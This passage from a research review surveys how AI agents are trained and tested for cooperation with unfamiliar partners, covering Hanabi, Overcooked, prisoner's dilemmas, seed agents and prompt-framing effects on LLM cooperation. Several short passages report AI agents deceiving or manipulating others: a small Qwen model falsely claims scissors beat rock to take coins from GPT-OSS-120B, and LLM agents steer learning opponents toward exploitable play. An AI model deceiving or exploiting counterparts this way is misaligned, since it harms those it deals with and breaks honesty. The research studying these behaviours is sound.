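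Suppose an agent thinks that one of its cards has a 50% chance of being playable. Its training partner pointed at playable cards 90% of the time and at unplayable ones 10% of the time, so if that partner points at the card, the chance that it is playable rises to 90%. If a new partner points at both kinds equally often, its pointing leaves the chance at 50%. An agent that still interprets pointing as it did in training will play the card, and half the time it will lose a life.

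Off-belief learning, a method from 2021, avoids this error by interpreting the partner's past moves as if they were random. A hint then conveys only its literal content, such as "this card is a 3". The method trains a network to estimate the hidden cards on that assumption, uses the estimates to train a better policy, and repeats the process starting from that policy.

In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) identified a weakness in this procedure. The network first learns from random players' games, which score close to zero, but the method then uses it in the games of a policy that reaches about 20 points, where the situations are very different. The network's estimates become unreliable and may include hands that the hints have already ruled out.

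Their remedy separates the policy that creates the situations from the policy that the agent uses to interpret them. Call these πb and πT. The procedure for each step of a game is:

1. Let πb play the real game, so that the network encounters the situations it will face later.
2. Use the network's current estimate to draw a possible set of hidden cards.
3. Let πT choose a move as if those cards were the real ones, and work out what would follow.
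4. Train the network to recover the hidden cards from what the player would then observe.

The network thus learns what πT's moves would imply in situations that πT might never reach. In a harder version of Hanabi with two lives and no check for impossible hands, the original network produced a possible hand only about 83% of the time, compared with more than 99.5% for the new one. Cross-play scores rose from 16.7 to 21.2 after the first round of training and from 22.5 to 23.8 after the third.

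Cui and colleagues applied the same idea to the policy itself, using 3,200 recorded games played by the partner the agent would later meet. When that partner was a bot trained to imitate people, the average score rose only from 16.2 to 16.6, but the agent caused 29% fewer of the outright losses that follow three wrong plays. Reliable estimates in unfamiliar situations prevent some serious errors, but most of the difficulty of playing with a different kind of partner remains.

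### Adapting to teammates during play

An agent could instead learn about its teammates while playing with them. *JaxAHT* (2026) compares methods for ad hoc teamwork with equal amounts of training and careful tuning, which earlier comparisons often lacked. No method was best on every task. Agents with a separate component for modelling their teammates did better in Overcooked, about the same in a foraging task and much worse in a small version of Hanabi. The paper attributes the Overcooked result to the cooks' need for complementary roles, which makes the best response depend strongly on what the partner is doing. The prediction penalty in Cross-Environment Co-Play may also help less in tasks without such roles.

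*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents designed to adapt from the history of play without any change to their networks. The agents learned from recordings of other agents improving alongside 80 trained partners, and were then tested with hand-written partners. In familiar kitchens, the two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, compared with 7.4 for an agent acting at random. In new kitchens, they averaged 2.6 and 6.9, against 8.0 for the random agent. Most of the points came from partners that could do the whole job alone, and scores hardly improved over 100 games with the same partner. Larger networks and longer histories made little difference. Cross-Environment Co-Play did produce adaptation, perhaps because its agents learned by playing with their partners and met test partners more like those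 in training.

An agent that works well as the only newcomer on a team may also do badly when several copies of it join. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which three agents each choose 0 or 1 and win if exactly one chooses 1. When the unfamiliar agents choose 1 with probability 1/3, a single newcomer wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does, and two newcomers that follow the same random rule can't do better. But if one newcomer always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0, they win whenever the third agent chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time. Training one newcomer at a time doesn't reward this division of roles.

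### Programs written by language models

Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens to make conventions matter more. In these kitchens, the recipe changes and only one cook can see it. The other must learn it by pressing a button that reveals the recipe but carries a penalty, by watching which ingredients the partner chooses, or from feedback after a delivery. Wrong deliveries lose points. Training with varied starts was no longer enough, and none of the four training methods they tested did well in cross-play.

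Language models have since largely overcome this difficulty. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) asked models to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. Each model had two hours to write and revise its program, which it could test only in self-play. Separate attempts used differently worded instructions and shared no results. The finished programs played without further help from the model. The table compares average scores in the new kitchens.

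| How the second cook learns the recipe | Self-play agents, own partner | Self-play agents, cross-play | Best 2025 method, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra, cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's ingredients, small kitchen | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Partner's ingredients, wide kitchen | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Button, small kitchen | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
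| Button, ring-shaped kitchen | 164 | −12 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Feedback, small kitchen | 145 | −81 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Feedback, wide kitchen | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The feedback kitchens are the most informative, because no fixed convention can work with every partner. The programs had to signal, notice when a signal failed and settle on a new one during the game, much like the agents that toss a coin after a failure. Programs written by different models also cooperated better than agents from the best earlier method did with one another.

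The models' instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues told them to maximise their self-play score instead, the more capable models showed a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The more capable models were thus better at both finding and avoiding specialised conventions.

The models may have benefited from reading about the game, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and no model could reconstruct one exactly. The programs also worked well together in two newly designed kitchens. Broader shared knowledge is harder to rule out. Models trained on similar text may tend to choose the same signals, just as copies of one model tend to name the same city, and this would help them less with a partner that thinks differently.

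In Hanabi, high cross-play scores within one method can be misleading. Agents trained by two methods scored over 24 out of 25 with separately trained agents from the same method, but 4.4 and 5.6 with a bot that follows conventions human players use. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 19.5 with one another and 14.9 with the bot. When the model received a written description of the conventions, its programs scored 20.3 with the bot. Neural networks that trained by self-play while also imitating such programs did best, scoring about 24 with one another and 22 with the bot. Where partners follow a known convention, describing it can therefore work much better than training agents not to rely on conventions.

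### What gridworlds leave out

Overcooked and the foraging task are gridworlds, simulations in which agents move between squares and choose from a handful of actions. In the two studies of environment variety, the generated environments differ only in where things start, while the actions, rules and scoring stay the same. Good results in these new environments therefore do not show that an agent could cope with a new recipe, a broken pot or a different job.

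The tests cover an equally narrow range of social situations. Most involve two agents, and the games with people lasted only 200 time steps and used two kitchens. Chirra and colleagues warn that their results, which come from simulated games and bots, are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

The shared reward also means that an agent gains nothing by exploiting its partner. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of research on ad hoc teamwork assumes a shared reward, although the definition of the problem allows each agent to have its own. A cook trained this way never has to decide whether to help a partner that leaves it all the work. Mixed-motive training, the subject of the next section, has to prepare agents for that choice.

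## Training self-interested agents to cooperate with strangers

When each agent earns its own reward, training has to produce an agent that cooperates with willing partners and stops cooperating with exploiters. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually produces one that defects against everybody.

### Why independent learners defect

Each independent learner adjusts its policy to raise its own reward and treats other agents as part of the environment. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, defecting in a single round of the standard prisoner's dilemma earns an average of 1 + q points more than cooperating, so training keeps making defection more likely.

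Repeating the game helps only if the co-player responds to what the agent does. Suppose it cooperates with probability c after the agent cooperates and d after the agent defects. The co-player's cooperation in the next round is worth 3 extra points to an agent that cooperates in that round and 4 to one that defects, or 3.5 on average to an agent that still chooses at random. Looking one round ahead, cooperating pays only if

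3.5(c − d) > 1 + q.

When q is 1/2, c − d must exceed 0.43. But an untrained co-player acts at random regardless of what happened before, so c − d is close to zero. Both agents therefore learn to defect before either has learned to retaliate.

Language models start out more cooperative, but the same training can remove this tendency. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families as independent learners. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model at first scored higher than it would have under mutual defection, then drifted down towards that level. The prompt called the actions A and B and did not name the game.

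In the second example, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round, and each privately draws rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players send one message each and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, for a total of 55 points, or an average of 27.5 each. If they reveal their hands truthfully and let the winner take everything, the total is 100, and each averages 50 over many rounds. The trained agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for every coin.

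A model trained against a fixed partner learned to exploit it more deliberately. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they set to reason only briefly. The small model sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim.

### Inferring the co-player during play

Weis and colleagues found that independent learners can learn to cooperate if they train with a suitable mix of co-players. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1, so cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2.

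Each learning agent is a small neural network that reads the whole history of a 100-round game. It plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent has to work out from the moves which kind of co-player it faces.

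Weis and colleagues examined the stages of learning in separate experiments. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify a new strategy within a game and switch to the best response, for example by defecting against a co-player that always defects. This is in-context learning because the agent's behaviour changes during the game while its network stays the same.

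They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the co-player's best response while keeping the larger share of the gains. Suppose the extorting agent, A, always defects after B defects, but cooperates 75% of the time after B cooperates. Each time B cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gets back an average of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 in the next round. B therefore does best by always cooperating, and earns 0.5 a round. A receives 2 points a round from B and gives up an average of only 0.75, so it earns 1.25. An agent that adapts during play is vulnerable to extortion because it learns that giving in earns more than the 0 it would get from mutual defection.

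Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extortionate agents against each other. If both follow the rule in the example, each gets back 1.5 points for every point it gives up by cooperating, so each gains by cooperating more often. As the 75% rises towards 100%, both rules approach tit for tat and both payoffs approach 1. In the experiment, each agent pressured the other into cooperating more within a game, and training then reinforced the change.

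Training on the mixed pool combines these stages. Playing against the fixed strategies keeps the agents adaptable, which encourages other agents to extort them, and mutual extortion pushes them towards cooperation. In ten runs from different random starting points, agents trained this way converged to cooperation, whether they used a standard learning method or a new one that simulates 15 rounds ahead before each move.

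Two experiments that each changed one part of the set-up support this explanation. In one, Weis and colleagues told agents at the start who their co-player was, by giving them either the fixed strategy's five probabilities or a flag showing that the co-player was another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies from the pool. Both changes led to mutual defection. When agents are told who they are playing, they can respond well to each fixed strategy without learning to infer anything from its moves, so a learning co-player has no adaptation to exploit. Without the fixed strategies, agents meet too little variety to make inference worth learning. Varied partners also help in tasks with a shared reward, but there they are used to prevent agents from relying on one convention.

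The change between training and testing was small. The test strategies were the same general kind as the fixed strategies in training, the game stayed the same, and the learners that came to cooperate had trained together. Pairing learners from separate runs would be a better test of cooperation with strangers. The final agents mostly defect against fixed strategies that do not reward cooperation, which protects them from constant defectors but also leads them to exploit unconditional cooperators. The extortion experiment used an agent trained only on fixed strategies, so it is unclear how well agents from the mixed pool resist a new extortioner.

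When Weis and colleagues trained two extortionate agents together with the standard method, the agents first moved towards cooperation but sometimes returned to defection. The researchers hope their approach will extend to large language models, which already adapt to what they read, but their evidence comes from small networks playing one game.

### Building reciprocity into the learning rule

Another approach changes the learning rule so that agents reward cooperation and punish defection. Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage measures how much better a move turned out than the agent would normally expect, and ordinary training strengthens moves in proportion to it. Write A for the agent's advantage and B for its co-player's. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time t with

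Aₜ + β × Bₜ × (a weighted sum of the agent's earlier advantages),

where β sets the strength of the extra term and recent moves count more.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its co-player, and β is 1. If the earlier advantages sum to +2, the new value is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, so training encourages cooperation. If they sum to −2, the new value is −5, so training discourages cooperation more than the original −1 would. The agent thus learns to help a co-player only when things have gone well so far. It needs access to the co-player's advantages only during training.

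The table gives average scores per round in Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues trained the greedy agents separately, as independent learners.

| Training | Paired with its own copy | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Rewarding agents for the group's total reward produced the best cooperation but left them easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained somewhat less from cooperation but lost little to greedy agents. When the researchers trained a new agent specifically to score well against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate. However, the method did not always work. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and three attempts to train another model, Olmo3 7B, with the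 same settings ended in malformed output.

An agent that can influence how others learn may also use that influence for its own benefit. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents could steer learning opponents towards exploitable play in some games and towards mutual cooperation in others.

Reciprocal Q-augmentation needs less information, because the agent sees only its own rewards and both players' actions. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, start from a Q-function, which estimates the total reward an agent can expect after a given pair of actions. The agent also learns to predict how its co-player will respond to each action it might take. It then adds an estimate of what the outcome would be worth if the two players swapped places:

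cooperative value = Q(own action, co-player's action) + α × Q(predicted response, own action).

In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. In a single round with α = 1 and correct predictions, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3 = 6, while defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates whatever the other does, which makes it easy to exploit.

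To prevent this, Morri and colleagues train a second policy that subtracts the extra term instead of adding it. The agent begins with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total, G, of its disappointments:

new G = max(0, old G + expected value − value after the co-player's actual move).

When G passes a set threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, resets G to zero and then returns to cooperation.

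Their tests used an exploiter that kept learning throughout. It was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, because pairs of PPO agents had cooperated least in earlier comparisons. The table's second column gives separate scores for an agent that always uses the cooperative policy and for its exploiter. The other columns give the two players' combined scores. The traveller's dilemma is the undercutting game from CoopEval, here with numbers from 2 to 10.

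| Game | Cooperative agent, exploiter | Two PPO agents | Switching agent trained in advance, with PPO | Switching agent still learning, with PPO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.7, 3.7 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 2.9, 3.8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 4.9, 8.5 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

Switching made cooperation the more profitable choice for the exploiter. But the exploiter had a long training period to discover this, and a stranger that never adapts would not become more cooperative. When both agents used the cooperative policy, the method also worked in games where the players had different payoffs, as long as they had the same actions and ranked outcomes similarly.

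Results were weaker in a small version of Cleanup, the simulation with apples and a dirty river. Each agent could zap the other to disable it for five rounds. Two PPO agents had a combined score of 14, compared with 16 when one was a switching agent and 18 when one always used the cooperative policy. These differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with about 11,000 for two cooperative agents together. Punishment may be less useful here because a disabled agent can't clean the river. The method is also limited to two players, because with more it would be harder to tell whom to punish.

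### Seed agents among unmodified models

A developer usually can't retrain every agent that its own agent will meet. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), Hsing, Zheng and colleagues tested whether one trained agent, which they call a seed, can make the others more cooperative.

The training used the Red-Black Game, in which two teams of five agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Before each round, team members speak in turn and then choose their team's move by majority vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by 3, 5 and 10 in rounds 5, 8 and 10, which increases the temptation to defect.

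Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on examples from 10,000 games that a larger model, Kimi-K2, had generated in five scenarios, such as a pandemic and climate policy. They selected examples in which an agent chose to cooperate and argued for it on principle, whatever the opponents had done. They then tested the fine-tuned model in three new scenarios: an abstract version, a trade war and a dispute over computer chips.

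A single seed teamed with four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B raised the average cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. A team of five seeds cooperated 95.6% of the time. The next table gives the results for teams of five by model and scenario, in percent. The Qwen figures come from a separate set of runs on two of the scenarios.

| Seeds | Qwen, trade | Qwen, chips | Llama, abstract | Llama, trade | Llama, chips | Mistral, abstract | Mistral, trade | Mistral, chips |
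|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 38 | 62 | 64 | 70 | 36 | 46 | 42 |
| 1 | 36 | 80 | 90 | 94 | 92 | 79 | 66 | 52 |
| 2 | 72 | 88 | 98 | 96 | 90 | 76 | 63 | 77 |
| 3 | 88 | 90 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| 4 | 86 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 84 |

Each figure averages only five runs, and for some figures the runs varied widely. Three seeds can outvote the rest of the team, so the rows with one and two seeds are better evidence of persuasion. One seed was enough for Llama-3.1-8B but had little effect on Qwen in the trade war or on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B in the dispute over chips. In Qwen teams of ten or fifteen, a single seed raised cooperation to at least 98% in both scenarios, perhaps because the agents it persuaded then persuaded others.

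The seeds promoted cooperation mainly by arguing for it. When Hsing and colleagues let a lone seed state its vote but not its reasons, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%. Fine-tuning on general reasoning data did not have the same effect, since even five agents trained that way cooperated only 31% of the time. Prompting could work if the model was strong enough. When instructed to promote cooperation, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the seed, but Kimi-K2 did worse.

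Some of the effect persisted after the seeds left. In teams that had reached full cooperation with three seeds, cooperation fell to 82.5% when unmodified agents replaced the seeds. Persuasion can also spread defection. A seed trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation among Llama agents from 62% to 13%.

To test a larger change, Hsing and colleagues put the fine-tuned model into Sugarscape without further training. In this simulation, 100 agents on a grid need sugar and spice to survive. They negotiate trades in pairs, and either side can break its promise. When every agent was instructed to exploit others, fine-tuned agents completed 91.5% of their trades and had a survival rate of 85%, while unmodified agents completed 21.6% and had a survival rate of 13%. This is good evidence that the training carried over to a different environment, but not that it works with strangers, because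 the fine-tuned agents were trading with one another.

A second Sugarscape experiment mixed neutral, unmodified agents with "seeds", which were fine-tuned and also started with altruistic beliefs. Trades between seeds and unmodified agents succeeded 76% to 83% of the time. Trades among unmodified agents hardly improved, succeeding 34.8% of the time with no seeds, 34.5% when seeds made up a fifth of the population, and 38.2% when they made up half. In Sugarscape, a seed can influence only one trading partner at a time, whereas in a team discussion it reaches everyone at once.

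The seeds also raised contributions in a public goods game, which had no vote. As the number of seeds rose from none to four, average contributions by the unmodified agents rose from 58.5 to 73.4.

These results provide little evidence about exploitation. The training examples left out retaliation, and the welfare score adds both teams' points, so a round in which one team exploits the other counts as 0. A team that cooperated in every round against a team that always defected would lose 150 points, compared with 75 if it always defected too.

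### Moral rewards and other games

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned language models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using rewards that represent moral principles. Some of the learned behaviour carried over to four other simple games. But a model trained on a utilitarian reward, which counts both players' payoffs, cooperated even where cooperation was the wrong choice. Swapping the labels of the actions also changed how the models behaved. The models may therefore have partly learned to choose a particular action or label, rather than working out which action serves the principle.

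The choice of training game matters too. *Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning on a purely numerical game reduced harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35% when the game was a repeated public goods game, but not when it was a two-player game of reciprocity. The game also had to be suitably difficult for the model. Practice on simpler games can even be harmful. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took agents through a series of progressively more complex games, which lowered their payoffs in a later public goods game by 27.4%.

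Training agents to work as a team does not reliably make them cooperative in other settings either. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, using a single reward shared by the group. At several points during training, they tested it on social dilemmas it had not trained on.

In a public goods game without punishment, agents contributed an average of 49% of what they could give after 50 training steps and 81% after 100. The average fell to 31% after 150 steps and recovered only to about 50% by step 200. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

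The model also became worse at an eight-player stag hunt, which succeeds only if at least six players choose the stag. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff from hunting alone, but it did not become more selfish. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on individual tasks, so they can't tell whether the shared reward caused these changes.

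## The same incentives described differently

An agent may meet a familiar game in new words or new units. Changing the description while keeping the incentives fixed tests whether the agent responds to the incentives themselves. The simplest change is to multiply every payoff by a positive constant k, as when a price list switches from dollars to cents. The continuation chance needed for cooperation under permanent retaliation is then

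(kT − kR)/(kT − kP) = (T − R)/(T − P).

Multiplying the standard payoffs by ten gives 50, 30, 10 and 0, and the threshold stays at 20/40 = 1/2. Adding the same number to every payoff also leaves the threshold unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between payoffs. Retelling the game as a business deal or a favour between friends doesn't change the payoffs at all. An agent that cares only about its points should play all these versions the same way.

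An agent that cares about something besides its payoffs might behave differently when they are all multiplied by a positive number k. Suppose it values being cooperative at a fixed 1 point. In a single round against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3k + 1 and defecting 5k, so the agent cooperates only if k is at most 1/2. Defecting at larger k is not a mistake, because the extra 2k points outweigh the value it places on cooperating. A change in behaviour therefore shows that the agent is sensitive to presentation, but finding the reason requires further tests.

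### Ten payoff scales and five languages

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* applies this test to five commercial models. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation in which each agent had to minimise its penalties. Each agent received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten constants between 0.01 and 1,000, wrote the prompts in five languages and told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. Because the number of rounds was known, purely self-interested players would have defected throughout at every scale.

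The first two columns of figures show each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales. The last two show how many percentage points higher the cooperation rate was when agents were told they were cooperative than when they were told they were selfish.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Effect of persona, scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Effect of persona, larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
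| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation rate varied more than chance would explain. Grok 4.20 mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative as the penalties grew, whereas a fixed taste for cooperation would produce the opposite trend. Qwen3-235B became slightly less cooperative. Because the models moved in different directions, their average rate varied by only 15 points, and three of the five models varied by more than that.

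The persona results are stranger: at the two smallest penalty scales, every model cooperated more when told it was selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated less when told they were selfish, as expected, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more. In an interrogation, "cooperative" could also mean helpful to the police, which might explain some of these reversals. It would not explain why the direction of the effect depends on the size of the penalties.

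Sensitivity to scale also differed between languages. Within each model, the variation across scales was about twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive, and English was the most sensitive for four of the five models. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties but told agents to maximise their reward, so the differences between languages may come from this inconsistency rather than from language itself.

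The models do respond to real changes in incentives. The prompts came from *FAIRGAME* (2025), which also tested harsher and milder versions of the dilemma. All the models in that study were on average more selfish in the harsh version and more cooperative in the mild one.

### Personas, instructions and memory

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, changed the layout of the prompt instead of the numbers. Two copies of a model played ten rounds with the standard payoffs, and the prompt told each to be strategic and maximise its own payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as plain prose, a descriptive bullet list or a table. They separately varied the instructions and how agents saw the history of play. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Differences in brackets were not statistically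 significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Framing of the instructions | 19 | 3 | (9) | 9 |
| Format of the history | 6 | (3) | (14) | (1) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time when its persona was written in prose and 23% when it was a bullet list. The instructions were framed in standard game-theory terms, moral terms such as "exploit", or the language of risk, and the moral terms generally raised cooperation. A table and a narrative worked about equally well for presenting the history, with or without summary statistics. The amount of history can matter far more than its format. In the experiment described earlier, showing GPT-OSS-20B more past rounds sharply reduced its cooperation, although Liu and colleagues told the agents each time that there was a 99% chance of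 another round.

Most models were more sensitive to the persona's format when they played against a copy of themselves. Replacing the prose persona with the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents, and by 75 points when two copies played each other. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern. This is probably because two copies that both become a little less trusting also react to each other's defections. DeepSeek's cooperation changed by about 9 points less against its copy than against the scripted opponents.

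*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, gives an extreme example. Against a scripted player that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table persona than with the prose persona. Defecting earns 5 points against this player and cooperating earns 3, so 2 is the largest possible difference. The model must therefore have defected in essentially every round with the table and cooperated in essentially every round with the prose.

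Most changes of format have smaller effects. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small open models in several games. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, for example by adding moral language or a selfish persona, did so in 56 of 111. But one format change, listing the two actions in the opposite order, cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points.

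### Business partners and friends

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compares two stories about the same payoffs. In one, chief executives hold a business meeting, and in the other, friends look for a compromise. The table shows cooperation rates in two of the four games. In the harmony game, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does.

| Model | Dilemma, business | Dilemma, friends | Harmony, business | Harmony, friends |
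|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% | 91% | 86% | 100% |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the rates off charts that Lorè and Heydari had published and converted them into approximate counts out of 300, rather than running the models themselves. Small differences are unreliable as a result, but a jump from 0% to 99% is far too large to be an error in reading a chart. The models are also several generations old.

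The benchmark converts the difference between the two sets of choices into a robustness score, where 1 means identical behaviour and 0 means complete reversal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives GPT-3.5 about 0.94 and GPT-4 about 0.05. GPT-3.5 usually failed to cooperate in the harmony game, where defecting has no advantage, and it was stable partly because its choices depended little on the payoffs. GPT-4 played that game perfectly under both stories.

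### Remembered games

These effects may occur because models recall what people usually do in a famous game instead of working out what the payoffs imply. If so, a description that resembles the textbook version would produce the textbook behaviour, and a different description might not.

The best tests alter a game so that the answer a model remembers becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of a ten-round dilemma so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in the last round of 32% of games, as if it still faced the ordinary game, where defecting at the end earns a higher payoff.

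Bin Tareaf also altered the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, and people tend to reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which put its threshold near the usual human one. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10. Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill, the one trained for reasoning, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point.

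Simply disguising a game is a weaker test, because a model may still recognise it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reworded noughts and crosses and the matchstick game Nim. The models often identified the original games from the rules and played about as well as before, so their mistakes seemed to come from poor reasoning during play, not from a faulty memory of the game.

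*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models also reason in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its evidence is that they faced opponents that no earlier tournament had included, played in distinct styles and explained how they were adapting. The new opponents are the strongest evidence, because different styles could come from different training data and a written explanation may not describe what produced the move.

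### Words that trigger a role

Models may also treat certain words as instructions about what kind of character to play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, removed the recognisable features of the prisoner's dilemma one at a time. The table gives cooperation rates over 50 rounds between copies of the same model.

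| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, payoffs doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions also renamed "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

For the three larger models, the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" mattered much more than the name of the game or the size of the payoffs. Llama-3-8B, however, defected in the named game but often cooperated when the name was removed, so the name may have prompted it to defect.

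Measurements inside Llama-3-8B suggest that wording affects the model's choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos estimated which action the model favoured after each of its 32 layers. With the usual labels, it leaned towards defection for most of the layers, swung to 95% cooperation near the end, then fell back to 39% at the last layer. With neutral labels, the late rise in cooperation disappeared. The researchers also moved the model from certain defection to 92.5% cooperation by changing one component of its internal activity. They did not try this on the larger models.

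Other studies give mixed support. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that the vast majority of models defected in 490 dilemmas that consisted only of payoffs, and that adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories made models more self-interested. Most models also defected almost constantly in CoopEval, which used neutral action names. But *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models still cooperated more than people when the actions were called blue and yellow, so the word "cooperate" can't explain every model's cooperation.

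### Trouble with numbers

The largest effects in the payoff-scale experiment appeared near the bottom of the range, where penalties were fractions such as 0.02. Such fractions are rarer in text than whole numbers, and models split them into tokens differently. Whole-number changes have often had smaller effects. Doubling the payoffs and adding 1 hardly affected the larger models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's test, and larger multiples made no qualitative difference in the similarity experiment described earlier.

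An experimenter could separate the effect of a payoff's size from the effect of its notation by comparing "2 cents" with "0.02 dollars". The amounts are equal, so any difference in cooperation would come from the notation. The payoff-scale researchers suggest another comparison, in which the prompt ranks the outcomes in words, without numbers.

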